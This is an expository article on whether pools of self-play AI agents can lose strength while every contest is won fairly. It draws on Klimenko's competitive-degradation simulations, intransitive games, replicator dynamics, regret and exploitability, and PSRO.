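# Competitive degradation in population-based self-play: can a pool of AI agents lose strength while every winner wins fairly?

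## Self-play, training pools and matchups that go in circles

Self-play trains an AI agent by having it compete against copies or earlier versions of itself. The agent starts with little or no skill and its opponents improve as it does, so it usually faces opponents near its own level. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the use of self-play in Go, chess, poker and video games, where it has produced strategies beyond human expertise.

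The method rests on the assumption that an agent that beats its predecessor is a better agent, which is true in some games but not others. Where it is false, training may go in circles, or conceivably even make the agents weaker. In *Complex competitive systems and competitive thermodynamics*, Klimenko (2013) described simulated populations that lost strength although the stronger side won every contest, and called this competitive degradation. His competitors were abstract particles, so his result does not settle whether a pool of trained AI agents can decline in the same way. Stating that question exactly requires a few ideas from game theory.

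### How self-play works

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), is a basic example of self-play. As Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) explain in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, it starts with a neural network with random parameters. Given a board position, the network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. A search procedure uses these outputs to look ahead and choose moves for both sides. At the end of the game, the program records +1 for a win, 0 for a draw or -1 for a loss. It then adjusts the network to bring the estimate closer to the actual result and the move probabilities closer to the search's choices. The program plays its next games with the adjusted network. In chess, AlphaZero surpassed Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, after about four hours of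 training. *Learning to Play* (2026) compares this process to a dragon biting its own tail, because the system produces its own training data.

In AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, the best player so far generated all the training games. After each round of training, the new version played a match against that player and replaced it only if it won more than 55% of the games. AlphaZero dropped the match and always used the latest network. Neither rule required a new version to beat versions older than the one it replaced.

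### Why keep a pool of opponents

Many later systems also use old versions of the agent as opponents. The training program periodically saves a copy of the agent, called a checkpoint. The checkpoints and the current agent form a training pool, from which the program draws opponents.

One reason for this is stability. If the agent and its opponent are the same network, every update to the agent also changes its opponent. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) therefore draws a past version at the start of each episode and keeps it fixed until the end. In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017), when simulated "ants" in a race to a goal trained against the most recent version of their rival, one side got ahead early and the other never recovered. Training against randomly chosen old versions was steadier and produced more robust agents.

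The other reason is forgetting. An agent that plays only against its latest version gets no practice in beating older ones. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), about a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors. An agent that prefers rock is replaced by one that prefers paper, then scissors, then rock again, so each version beats the one before it but the agent ends up where it started. One remedy is fictitious self-play, in which the agent plays against a mixture of all past strategies. This is slow because many old opponents are too weak to teach it anything. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the common refinement, which is to choose harder opponents more often.

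How narrow an agent can become without a pool is visible in drone racing. Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained four agents alongside one another with no stored opponents. Those four avoided each other almost perfectly, because they had settled into complementary racing lines. But when copies of a single one of them raced together, they completed only about 60% of the race on average. Agents that had trained against their own checkpoints managed about 90% in the same test. Adding fixed opponents from other training methods helped further once the track held more drones than in training. (A pool whose members also have different roles, such as finding the others' weaknesses, is a league.)

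A pool does not always help. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) found that card-game agents trained against their current selves won 43.5% of games against the hardest of three scripted opponents, while agents trained against checkpoints won 40.6%. The order was the same with a second learning algorithm. The suggested explanation is that old checkpoints make mistakes the agent already knows how to exploit, so games against them use up training time. That is plausible, but results against three scripted opponents are weak evidence of how often either agent would lose to an adversary that searched for its weaknesses.

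### Payoffs, best responses and exploitability

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses. A payoff matrix lists the gain of the row player for every pair of strategies. For rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win, it is:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | -1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | -1 |
| Scissors | -1 | 1 | 0 |

A best response is the strategy that earns the most against a given opponent. If the opponent always plays rock, the best response is paper, which earns 1 per game. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each option. If the opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, rock earns 0 on average, scissors loses 1/4, and paper earns 1/2 - 1/4 = 1/4, so paper is again the best response.

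A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player can gain by changing alone. In rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each option with probability 1/3 at equilibrium, and neither can gain by changing because every reply to that mixture has an expected payoff of 0.

Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of this. *Student of Games* (2021) defines it as a player's average loss against a best response, relative to a Nash equilibrium. For a pair of strategies π₁ and π₂ the formula is

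exploitability = ½ [max u₁(π₁′, π₂) + max u₂(π₁, π₂′)]

where u₁ and u₂ are the two players' average payoffs and each maximum runs over all possible replies. If both players always choose rock, the exploitability is 1. If both use the half-rock mixture it is 1/4, and at the equilibrium it is 0. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses exploitability because tests against fixed opponents can reward brittle agents, which profit from those opponents' quirks and remain easy to beat themselves.

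Nobody can compute an exact best response in a very large game. According to *Approximate exploitability* (2020), the calculation is barely feasible for two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has roughly 10¹⁴ decision points, and many games are far larger. Researchers usually freeze the agent and train a new opponent against it instead.

*FootsiesGym* (McDonald, Tsang and Kerr, 2026) compares training methods in a stripped-down fighting game where attacks and movements counter one another. One method, EMAgnet, pulls an agent towards a running average of its own past parameters. EMAgnet agents had a positive average score against both versions of PPO, a standard algorithm, yet newly trained opponents exploited them more consistently than any other agents. The evidence is weak because the difference in exploitability between EMAgnet and the PPO versions was not statistically significant, the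 tuning was rough, and a trained opponent gives only a lower bound on what the best possible opponent could achieve. Still, head-to-head results show how well an agent does against its rivals but don't measure how hard it is for a new opponent to beat.

### Transitive and intransitive matchups

Matchups are transitive if, whenever agent A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. They are intransitive if at least one trio breaks this rule, for example when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

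*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) relates progress in self-play to whether a game is transitive or cyclic. In the paper's simplest transitive game, each agent has a rating, and the result of a match is the difference between the two ratings. An agent that improves against one opponent therefore improves against all of them, so self-play produces stronger agents. In a purely cyclic game, each agent's wins against some opponents balance its losses against others, and a long run of local improvements can produce no overall gain. Few games are purely transitive or purely cyclic, but Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every game in a broad class splits into a transitive part and a cyclic part.

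Matchups can go in circles even when the rules of the game are not circular. Klimenko (2015), in *Intransitivity in Theory and in the Real World*, gives the example of three dice where the higher throw wins. Each die beats the next with probability 5/9, and the last beats the first with the same probability. Dice numbered 2-4-9, 1-6-8 and 3-5-7, with each number on two faces, have this property.

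Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, argue that the games people actually play combine skill with a variety of styles that counter one another. They compare the resulting shape to a spinning top, with few circles among the very worst strategies, many in the middle, and few near the best. Their analysis of nine games fits this shape. *JiangJun* (2023) examined over 10,000 games of xiangqi (Chinese chess) from an online platform and also found intransitivity strongest at middling skill. If the shape is general, a pool should be most exposed to circles partway through training and least exposed if it gets close to perfect play.

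### Four champions

In an invented example, each agent has a skill level and one of three styles: rock, paper or scissors. In a match, the agent whose style counters the other's adds 3 points to its skill, and the higher total wins.

The first champion has skill 10 and plays rock. A paper player of skill 9 challenges it and wins 12 to 10. A scissors player of skill 8 then beats the paper player 11 to 9, and a rock player of skill 7 beats the scissors player 10 to 8. Each new champion has fairly beaten the one before. But the fourth champion would lose to the first by 7 to 10, because both play rock and only skill counts between them.

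Comparing the four properly requires a score against a reference group, meaning a fixed set of opponents. Klimenko uses relative ranking, which is wins minus losses as a share of games and runs from -1 to 1. The table shows relative ranking against three reference groups whose members all have skill 8.

| Champion | Against one agent of each style | Against scissors only | Against rock only |
|---|---|---|---|
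| First (10, rock) | +1/3 | +1 | +1 |
| Second (9, paper) | +1/3 | -1 | +1 |
| Third (8, scissors) | 0 | 0 | -1 |
| Fourth (7, rock) | -1/3 | +1 | -1 |

The fourth champion is stronger than the second against scissors players, by the widest possible margin, but weaker by the same margin against rock players. "Stronger" therefore has no meaning here until someone names the reference group. Klimenko proves that if every reference group ranks the agents in the same order, their matchups contain no circle. So if the matchups do contain a circle, some pair of agents must swap places in the ranking when the reference group changes.

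Some comparisons never reverse, whichever group of opponents is used. The fourth champion has the first one's style but less skill, so it would do no better against any opponent. Even so, the scissors-only group gives both a perfect score, which hides the decline. Simione and Nolfi (2019) similarly classify progress by opponent: local progress is against current competitors, historical progress against ancient ones, and global progress against new ones. The four champions made local progress at every step.

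The example gives no reason for the challengers to be less skilled each time. A challenger with more skill and the right style would also have won. Klimenko considers a similar system, with a skill axis and circular rules at every level of skill, and expects the population to cycle through the styles while its skill rises to the maximum. So circular matchups make a decline possible, but they aren't enough to cause one.

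### Five outcomes that look alike

From the outside, several different troubles can look like a pool that has stopped getting better.

- Stagnation: the pool stops gaining strength and stays where it is.
- Cycling: the pool returns to strategies it held before, with no net gain or loss.
- Forgetting: an agent loses the ability to beat opponents that it no longer meets in training, even if it is improving against the rest.
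- Erosive degradation: strength falls because information decays or because chance decides some of the contests, which can happen under any rules.
- Competitive degradation: a pool that has reached a near-steady state slowly loses strength although the stronger side wins every contest, which can happen only with intransitive matchups.

In *ShuttleArena* (2026), on simulated badminton, agents that trained mainly against recent checkpoints levelled off after about three million steps, which looks like stagnation. The training schedule then brought in more of the older checkpoints. Klimenko illustrates the two kinds of degradation with a business example. A company suffers erosive degradation if its old technical drawings fade until it can no longer make its products properly. It suffers competitive degradation, which is much harder to notice, if its managers follow every formal procedure but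 stifle initiative and let quality slide.

The outcomes can also occur together. In *Why Playing Against Diverse and Challenging Opponents Speeds Up Coevolution*, Benford and Lehre (2025) trace both cycling and forgetting to a lack of variety among opponents. If a pool keeps no opponents of a certain type, the trait that defeats them may disappear too. An agent that has forgotten something this way may be weaker overall or merely different, and its win rate against the current pool isn't enough to tell which.

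Three questions remain. Does competitive degradation happen in self-play, or only in simulations like Klimenko's? How would the people running a training pool detect it if each new agent kept beating the last? Where else could it happen once general AI systems such as language models also learn by competing with copies of themselves?

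## Competitive degradation in simulated competition

The idea of competitive degradation comes from combustion engineering. Computer models of turbulent flames often use notional particles that carry chemical properties and mix with their neighbours by averaging. Klimenko (2012), in *Mixing, entropy and competition*, describes what happens when the averaging is replaced by a contest that one particle wins and the other loses. Without the chemistry, this is a general model of competition, and simulations of it provided the original evidence for competitive degradation.

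### A contest with copying

The model has a fixed number of particles, each with a list of properties y. At every step the program pairs particles and compares their properties under a fixed rule. A particle keeps its properties until it loses. It then gets a copy of the winner's properties in place of its own, usually with a random change that Klimenko calls a mutation. Mutations are mostly harmful because there are far more ways to be weak than to be strong.

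No particle has a built-in fitness. Its strength depends on its opponents, and Klimenko measures it by relative ranking, which he writes as

r(y, [f]) = ∫ R(y, y′) f(y′) dy′

Here f describes how the reference group is distributed over the possible properties, and R(y, y′) is 1 if y beats y′, -1 if it loses and 0 if they draw. The chance of winning is (1 + r)/2, counting a draw as half a win. If f is the current population, a particle's ranking can change even if the particle does not, because its opponents are changing.

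Given a mild continuity condition, transitive rules also permit an absolute ranking, which assigns each particle a number so that the particle with the higher number wins every contest. A single cycle among the matchups makes such a ranking impossible.

### Fast settling, slow drift

Under transitive rules, a population first reaches what Klimenko calls a quasi-equilibrium, in which it changes only slowly. Losing particles become copies of stronger ones, mutations make those copies weaker than their parents by varying amounts, and the two effects soon balance.

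The slow change can only raise the top rank, because the particle that holds it, the leader, cannot lose to a weaker one. When a mutation occasionally produces a copy stronger than the leader, that copy becomes the new leader and the rest of the population moves up behind it. Klimenko simulated this process, called competitive escalation, with a million particles and mutations of which about 4% were improvements. The population's rank rises at a speed proportional to the average gain from improving mutations, and the rise ends when the leader reaches the highest possible rank.

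Under intransitive rules, every particle, including the leader, may have some opponent that beats it, so the population can lose its best properties in a fair contest. In his 2012 list of behaviours, Klimenko defines competitive degradation as the case where a system "reaches a quasi-equilibrium state which slowly loses its competitiveness". A population that starts out unusually strong may also lose competitiveness before it reaches that state, but this early loss doesn't count as competitive degradation.

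Klimenko describes two ways to add erosive degradation to the model. One is to give particles a limited lifetime, after which the program replaces them with random ones. Eventually the leader is replaced too, and the population drifts weakly downwards. The other is to let chance decide some of the contests, which has a similar effect because the leader can then lose to a weaker particle.

His own simulations exclude both causes, because properties last until a winner overwrites them and the stronger particle always wins. In real training, a single game between two agents is a noisy test of which is stronger. If a real training pool got weaker, researchers would have to rule out erosion before attributing the decline to intransitive matchups.

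### Copying errors that prevent degradation

Klimenko proves that intransitive rules cannot cause degradation if the copying errors belong to a family he calls Gibbs mutations, after a type of probability distribution in statistical physics.

A Gibbs mutation never produces a copy that beats its parent. When the particles have an absolute ranking, the copy can be pictured as sliding down it in many tiny steps, with a chance of stopping at each step that depends only on its current position. The general definition, which also covers intransitive rules, starts from a target distribution f₀ over all possible properties. The program removes the properties that would beat the parent, halves the weight of those that would draw with it, and picks the copy at random from what remains of f₀.

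The theorem concerns a quantity called entropy,

S = -∫ f ln(f/f₀) dy + constant

which measures how close the population's distribution f is to f₀ and is greatest when the two are equal. It is not a measure of strength. Klimenko proves that with Gibbs mutations S rises until the population reaches f₀, whether or not the rules are transitive.

Suppose that W beats both A and B. When a W particle beats a B particle, the new copy may land on A, and when it beats an A particle, the copy may land on B. The rate of movement from B to A is proportional to f(B) × f₀(A), and the rate from A to B is proportional to f(A) × f₀(B), with the same constant in both. The net movement is therefore from the state with more than its share under f₀ to the one with less, which brings the population nearer to f₀. This argument doesn't depend on whether A beats B or whether W belongs to a circle with other particles,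 so it holds for any rules.

Once the population reaches f₀, it stops drifting. Competitive degradation therefore needs both intransitive rules and copying errors that don't fit the Gibbs formula, and real copying errors have no particular reason to fit it. With transitive rules, the exact kind of error matters much less. Klimenko proves that if no mutation is an improvement, a population with transitive rules still converges to an equilibrium, although its entropy may dip on the way. He has no matching theorem for intransitive rules.

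### The long run

Klimenko's 2013 review includes a long simulation in which the decline is visible. 64,000 particles move randomly over a flat area for 200,000 time steps, and only nearby particles can compete. Each particle has three properties that add up to 1, displayed as amounts of red, green and blue. When two particles compete, the one with the smaller value in at least two of the three properties wins.

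A pure colour such as (1, 0, 0) is the strongest, because nearly every opponent has more of the other two colours. An even mixture (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) is the weakest against opponents spread uniformly over all mixtures. The three colours are equally strong, and intransitive triplets exist near every point. Klimenko kept all settings constant during the run, so nothing from outside caused the changes that followed.

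The particles form patches of a single colour. Klimenko calls this competitive cooperation, the formation of structures with milder competition within them than between them. Neighbours in a green patch are all greenish, so a loser's properties change little when a winner overwrites them. Particles also tend to meet others of similar strength. Most of the serious contests happen at the borders between patches. Klimenko warns that the particles only seem to coordinate their efforts, because each one just follows the contest rule and mutates at random.

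At the start of one stretch of the run that he describes in detail, green dominates the area. The greenest particle is close to pure green, but its green value slips further below 1 over time. Green almost loses control between steps 80,000 and 81,000. Then a lucky mutation produces a purer green, and green particles retake the area. The green value soon starts slipping again, and green loses territory to a growing number of challengers and collapses at about step 82,000.

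No colour is strong enough to replace blue straight away. Patches form and dissolve, and competition spreads from the borders into the interiors. Its intensity, which Klimenko defines as the average change in a loser's properties in one step, becomes extremely high. Eventually a series of mutations produces a strong red, which takes over the contested regions, overcomes the remaining blue and dominates the whole area just before step 86,000.

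Red's purest particle, its strongest member, is already getting weaker while red's share of the population is still growing. Anyone who watched only the share would have thought that red was getting stronger.

Klimenko calls the whole sequence a leaping cycle: a new structure emerges, grows quickly, holds a dominant position, declines, and then collapses or survives in a small niche. In an ordinary cycle the population improves locally all the way round and returns to the same states. In a leaping cycle the dominant structure degrades and a different one replaces it. (If no strong challenger is around, the old structure may also recover, as green did once.)

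The decline also appears with a yardstick other than the purest particle. In 2012 Klimenko plotted the whole population's ranking against uniformly spread opponents in simulations under the same rules. The ranking repeatedly fell and recovered, and the particles' properties were more scattered when it was low.

Each new dominant colour starts out strong again, so the run contains repeated declines but no permanent one. This pattern is almost inevitable because the population cannot leave the triangle of possible colours, and the triangle's three corners are equally good. If a training pool behaved the same way, its current agents could be weaker than their ancestors for long periods, but later agents might regain the lost strength.

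### How a weaker particle wins

Individual contests under Klimenko's rules can be worked out by hand. The numbers below come from such a calculation, not from his reported results. The example uses three particles, all nearly pure red.

| Particle | Red | Green | Blue | Beats | Wins against uniformly spread opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | C | 96.1% |
| B | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.00 | A | 94.2% |
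| C | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 | B | 92.2% |

B beats A because it has less red and less blue. C beats B because it has less red and less green. But when both face opponents of every kind, each winner is weaker than the particle it beats.

The percentages come from the formula a² + b² + c², which gives the chance that a particle (a, b, c) beats a uniformly drawn opponent. The particle wins if its opponent has more of at least two colours. The chance that the opponent has more of both the second and the third colour is (1 - b - c)², which equals a² because the three values add up to 1. The other two pairs of colours give b² and c² in the same way. These cases don't overlap, because the opponent's values also add up to 1 and so it can't have more of all three colours. For A, the chance of winning is 0.9604 + 0.0001 + 0.0001 = 0.9606.

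Only about 3.9% of uniformly random challengers would beat A, and about 99.5% of those have less red than A. The 99.5% figure slightly exaggerates the danger, because about half of these challengers are mainly green or blue, and a particle with almost no red can be an excellent green particle. Strength is a fairer measure, and about 98% of the challengers that beat A do worse than A against uniformly spread opponents. A leader near the top of a transitive ranking is also surrounded by weaker particles, but none of them can beat it.

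The three particles also form a cycle, since A beats C with less green and less blue. If A is still nearby when C appears, it can overwrite C. The decline lasts only if the A particles disappear before C meets them. This can happen because the model keeps no record of losers and because contests are local. Once B has overwritten every A in the neighbourhood, the A particles elsewhere can't compete with C there.

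This calculation shows that single steps can reduce strength, but not that these steps outnumber the ones that increase it, which is why the simulation is needed. Every round of selection, before mutations, improves the population's ranking against its own current members, so any decline has to happen despite that gain.

### Hidden degradation

In the colour simulation, a plot of the purest particle shows the decline. In other cases, a gain on one measure hides it. Klimenko's 2015 paper on intransitivity calls this hidden degradation and gives the example of industrial turbines. Manufacturers make turbines more efficient by cutting the safety margins of the parts. Each cut produces a visible gain and a slight increase in risk that hardly anyone notices. As the cuts add up, the turbines become more sensitive to fuel and servicing, until a small change such as a different fuel makes the latest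 design fail. Understanding the problem may not help a manufacturer, because one that refuses to cut its margins is likely to go out of business long before its rivals' turbines fail.

The turbine story is an illustration, with no data on actual turbines behind it. Klimenko tests the logic in a simulation where every particle is a strategy with a benefit and a risk. In the transitive version a strategy's score is its benefit minus its risk, and the higher score wins. The intransitive version makes small differences in risk count for very little. A beats B if the following quantity is positive:

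(benefit of A - benefit of B) - (risk of A - risk of B) × erf(|risk of A - risk of B|)

The error function, erf, is close to 0 for small differences and approaches 1 for large ones.

Suppose that, in this formula, each new strategy has 0.1 more risk and 0.05 more benefit than the last. Since erf(0.1) is about 0.11, the extra risk counts as only 0.011, and the new strategy beats the previous one by 0.039. After ten such steps, the risk has risen by 1 and the benefit by 0.5. Against the original strategy, the extra risk now counts as 0.84, so the original wins by 0.34. Under the transitive rule, the first new strategy would have lost to the original.

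The simulated population reached a quasi-equilibrium within about 20 time steps under either rule, and under the transitive rule it stayed there. Under the intransitive rule, benefit and risk rose together until the population collapsed into strategies low in both, and then the cycle repeated. Some cycles lasted about 30 steps and others about 100, but the longer cycle eventually prevailed.

Klimenko (2014), in *Entropy and Equilibria in Competitive Systems*, makes a sharper comparison with an earlier version. It ran 10,000 particles under the intransitive rule until step 410, then split the run into two branches and switched one to the transitive rule. Both branches climbed in much the same way at first, but the transitive branch then levelled off for good, while the intransitive branch collapsed. Even at step 590 the two populations had very similar distributions of rankings, so a snapshot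 of a population may be a poor guide to what it will do next.

This is the best-controlled evidence in Klimenko's work, because only the rule differs between the branches. It differs slightly from the decline of green, because during the climb the strategies do get better at beating their current rivals. They lose ground only against cautious strategies, which are rare or absent at the time. Klimenko distinguishes direct degradation from short-term escalation that undermines a population's stability, and says that either can end in collapse. In a training pool, tests against current members would show progress right up to the collapse, and only tests against cautious opponents would expose the weakness.

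### Which conditions are necessary

Klimenko's account of degradation involves five conditions, and the support for them is uneven.

| Condition | Support in Klimenko's work |
|---|---|
| Head-to-head results decide which particles spread | He assumes it throughout |
| Copying is imperfect, with errors outside the Gibbs family | The entropy theorem excludes degradation with Gibbs mutations; he explains degradation by mutations and intransitivity acting together |
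| Matchups are intransitive | He shows that this is necessary when the stronger side always wins |
| Intransitive triplets exist near every point | He observes degradation where this holds |
| Each particle meets only its neighbours | He observes degradation where this holds |

It is nearly proven that competitive degradation requires imperfect copying. If copies are perfect, no new properties appear, and only the proportions of the existing ones can change. Klimenko shows that with perfect copying and intransitive rules, small disturbances to a steady mixture produce oscillations that don't die away. The population therefore cycles rather than slowly losing strength, although his analysis covers only small disturbances.

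Klimenko gives some reasoning for requiring triplets near every point. If the rules are circular only on a large scale, and each neighbourhood has a clear order from weak to strong, he expects ordinary cycling, with local improvement all the way round. But neither of his simulations tests a case between that and triplets everywhere. The colour rules have triplets everywhere by design, and the formula for the risk-benefit rule also produces them everywhere. Two steps that each add 0.01 of risk and 0.00015 of benefit are enough to close a circle, and even smaller steps work.

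Localised competition has the weakest support. Klimenko suspects that competitive cooperation brings degradation with it, because milder competition inside a patch leaves more room for decline, and patches can form only if particles compete with their neighbours. However, he mentions no physical space when describing the risk-benefit simulations, and those populations collapsed anyway. Local contests may therefore matter for the slow decline of a dominant group but not for hidden decline. In 2012 Klimenko called the search for necessary and sufficient conditions "an outstanding problem".

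### How far the simulations go

Klimenko's wording has become firmer over time. In the 2012 paper, he wrote only that it "seems" possible for a population's ranking to decrease in some circumstances. A year later, he wrote that degradations are "unambiguously present" in his simulations. He went much further in the abstract of a ten-minute talk, *Complex cyclic behaviours in competitive systems and the ubiquitous nature of intransitivity* (2016), where he named intransitivity as the common cause of complex behaviour in economics, history, biology and technology.

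Of the claims, the evidence supports the middle one. The simulations show slow declines under rules where the stronger particle always wins, and neither outside change nor random judging can explain them. They don't establish how common such declines are. The results recorded for the colour simulation come from one long run, not an average over repeated runs, and its three properties are about as few as such a system can have. Klimenko says he isn't trying to model any specific process.

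AI agents differ greatly from particles. Mutations are random and usually harmful, whereas a learning algorithm changes an agent in ways that help it against its current opponents. This could protect a pool, because fewer changes are bad. It could also make degradation worse, because an algorithm that is good at finding changes that help an agent win would sooner find the harmful ones among them. Another difference is that a losing particle's properties are lost permanently, while many training programs save checkpoints and bring them back as opponents. Selection by head-to-head results carries over easily. For example, AlphaGo Zero's training matched each new version against the best player so far.

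*Complexity and intransitivity in technological development* (Klimenko, 2014) applies the framework to engineering decisions and gives an example of intransitivity in the competition between major car manufacturers. A brief search for Klimenko's name and terms found only his own papers, with no independent replication and no application to AI training. The search could easily have missed work that describes the same effect in other words, and researchers in evolutionary computation and game theory have studied closely related problems for decades.

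## What theorems say about progress and loss in a pool

Game theorists often describe a population of competing strategies with the replicator equation. Each strategy's share of the population grows or shrinks at a rate equal to the strategy's average payoff minus the population's average. Klimenko's contest with copying follows this equation if copies are perfect, because a strategy then gains copies in proportion to its wins minus its losses. The equation leaves out mutations and new strategies, which makes it a poor model of training but allows exact answers.

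### Rock-paper-scissors in small steps

Let r, p and s be the shares of rock, paper and scissors. The game is zero-sum, so the population's average payoff is zero and the equation becomes

dr/dt = r(s - p), dp/dt = p(r - s), ds/dt = s(p - r)

The growth rate of the product r × p × s is the sum of the three shares' growth rates, (s - p) + (r - s) + (p - r), which is zero, so the product never changes. The product is largest, at 1/27, when the shares are equal. Each smaller positive value corresponds to a closed loop around that point, which the population follows forever. *From Darwin to Poincaré and von Neumann* (Boone and Piliouras, 2019) states the same fact in terms of Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. The divergence between the population and the equilibrium stays constant.

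This holds only if time is continuous, but training happens in steps. Suppose each step multiplies a strategy's share by 1 + η × payoff, where η is the step size. The three payoffs add up to zero, so the three factors average 1. Positive numbers that average 1 have a product of less than 1 unless they are all equal, so r × p × s falls at every step and the population spirals outward. For example, if the population is half rock, a quarter paper and a quarter scissors, a step with η = 0.1 leaves rock at 0.5, raises paper to 0.25625 and lowers scissors to 0.24375, and the product falls by about 0.06%.

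Multiplicative weights, a standard learning algorithm also called Hedge, behaves the same way. *On incremental deployability* (2018) proves that the algorithm moves away from the balanced mixture in rock-paper-scissors. *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization* (2019) extends the instability analysis to versions of the game where wins and losses differ in size. Klimenko also saw mildly unstable oscillations when he simulated rock-paper-scissors with finite time steps.

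A population that starts near the balanced mixture thus slowly becomes easier to exploit, although the right strategy wins every contest. This looks much like competitive degradation, and it happens without copying errors. However, whether the population loses strength depends on how strength is measured. Against a reference group with one opponent of each type, every mixture of rock, paper and scissors scores zero, so the population loses nothing on that measure. The danger in practice is that a share close to zero can disappear from a finite pool. If paper dies out, rock takes over, and a single paper player from outside would then beat everyone.

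### Learning algorithms that keep coming back

Rock-paper-scissors is one example of a more general pattern. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) studies a large family of algorithms called "follow the regularized leader". A player using one of them adds up what each option would have earned so far and plays a mixture that favours the options with the highest totals. A penalty, called the regularizer, keeps the mixture from jumping to a single option. One choice of penalty gives the replicator equation.

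"Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning" proves that when players use regularized learning in a zero-sum game with an equilibrium that uses every option, almost every run in continuous time returns arbitrarily close to its starting point, infinitely often. This property, called Poincaré recurrence, also holds when the players use different regularization penalties, and in networks where each player faces several opponents in separate zero-sum games.

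The proof relies on two properties. If the state of learning is described by the differences between the options' accumulated payoffs, a set of starting points keeps its volume as it moves, so it can't shrink to a single point. A conserved quantity, such as the product of the three shares, stops the runs from escaping to infinity. A motion with both properties must keep returning close to where it started.

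This result assumes separate players. A single population playing against itself corresponds to two players who always hold identical mixtures. Such starting conditions are so rare that a result about "almost every run" could exclude them. For the replicator equation, Boone and Piliouras prove that a single population recurs if and only if the game has an equilibrium that uses every strategy. Otherwise, the strategies that belong to no equilibrium die out.

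Recurrence rules out a permanent decline in these games. A population that becomes easy to exploit will come back close to its original state, although the theorem doesn't bound how long this takes. But the theorem assumes a fixed list of strategies and continuous time, whereas a training pool's strategies change and its updates come in discrete steps. With finite steps, a run can drift away and never return.

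### When the average improves and the latest agent doesn't

In fictitious play, one of the oldest learning methods in game theory, each player repeatedly chooses the best response to the average of its opponent's past play. In two-player zero-sum games, the players' average play converges to an equilibrium, but their latest choices may not converge.

Suppose an agent uses fictitious play against its own history in rock-paper-scissors, starting with rock and switching only when another option is strictly better. It plays rock once, paper 3 times, scissors 6 times, rock 9 times, and so on, with each later run three choices longer than the one before. After 100 runs it has made 14,851 choices, and the last 297 were all rock. The best response to its whole history earns only about 0.007 per game against that history, while paper earns 1 per game, the maximum, against its current play.

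The average does well because regret is low. Regret is how much more a player would have earned per game by playing the best fixed strategy in hindsight. When the regrets of two players in a zero-sum game are added, their actual payoffs cancel, leaving the total that best responses would earn against the two average strategies. This total is exactly twice the exploitability of the pair of averages. Low regret therefore guarantees that the averages are hard to exploit, whatever the players' current strategies. For the continuous-time algorithms that Mertikopoulos and colleagues study, regret is at most a constant divided by the elapsed time, even while play cycles.

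Regret can vanish even while play moves away from the equilibrium. Bailey and Piliouras (2019), in *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, prove that gradient descent with a fixed step size has vanishing regret per game in two-by-two zero-sum games, and their proof relies on this movement. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) analyses a randomised version of multiplicative weights and finds that actual play gathers around deterministic choices, the opposite of a balanced mixture.

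The relevant guarantee depends on what the developers release. A theorem about the average strategy applies if they keep all the versions and draw one at random for each game, but it doesn't cover the newest network on its own. *On Separation Between Best-Iterate, Random-Iterate, and Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games* (2025) distinguishes guarantees for the latest strategy, for a randomly chosen step and for the best step so far. A guarantee for the best step is the weakest of the three. It's also hard to use in a large game, because finding the best step requires comparing exploitabilities that nobody can compute exactly.

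Some algorithms make the latest strategy converge. *Forward Looking Best-Response Multiplicative Weights Update Methods for Bilinear Zero-sum Games* (2021) modifies multiplicative weights so that each player looks ahead before updating. If the equilibrium is unique, the players' latest mixed strategies converge to it from a uniform start with suitable step sizes. So whether play cycles in a zero-sum game depends on the learning rule.

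### Adding best responses to a pool

All these algorithms assign a weight to every available option, which is impossible in chess or StarCraft. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues introduced in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), builds up a list of strategies instead:

1. Start with a small pool of agents for each player.
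2. Play the agents against one another and record the average results in a payoff matrix.
3. Compute a mixture over each pool, for example a Nash equilibrium of that matrix.
4. For each player, train a new agent against the opponent's mixture, as close to a best response as possible.
5. Add the new agents to the pools and repeat.

The method's behavior depends heavily on the mixture chosen in step 3. If all the weight goes to the newest agent, the method becomes plain self-play. Equal weights give a form of fictitious play. In a finite game with exact best responses, if the mixture is a Nash equilibrium, the process must end at an equilibrium of the full game, because each round either adds a new strategy or finds that no new strategy would help.

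It can get worse on the way there. The invented game below has three strategies, and each entry is the row player's gain.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | -1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | -3 |
| C | -1 | 3 | 0 |

Suppose that both pools contain only A. The best response is B, which beats A by 1, so exploitability is 1. PSRO adds B, and since B beats A, the equilibrium between them is to play only B. But C beats B by 3, so exploitability rises from 1 to 3, even though B was the best response to the old pool. The next round adds C, and the mixture of 3/5 A, 1/5 B and 1/5 C has an exploitability of zero.

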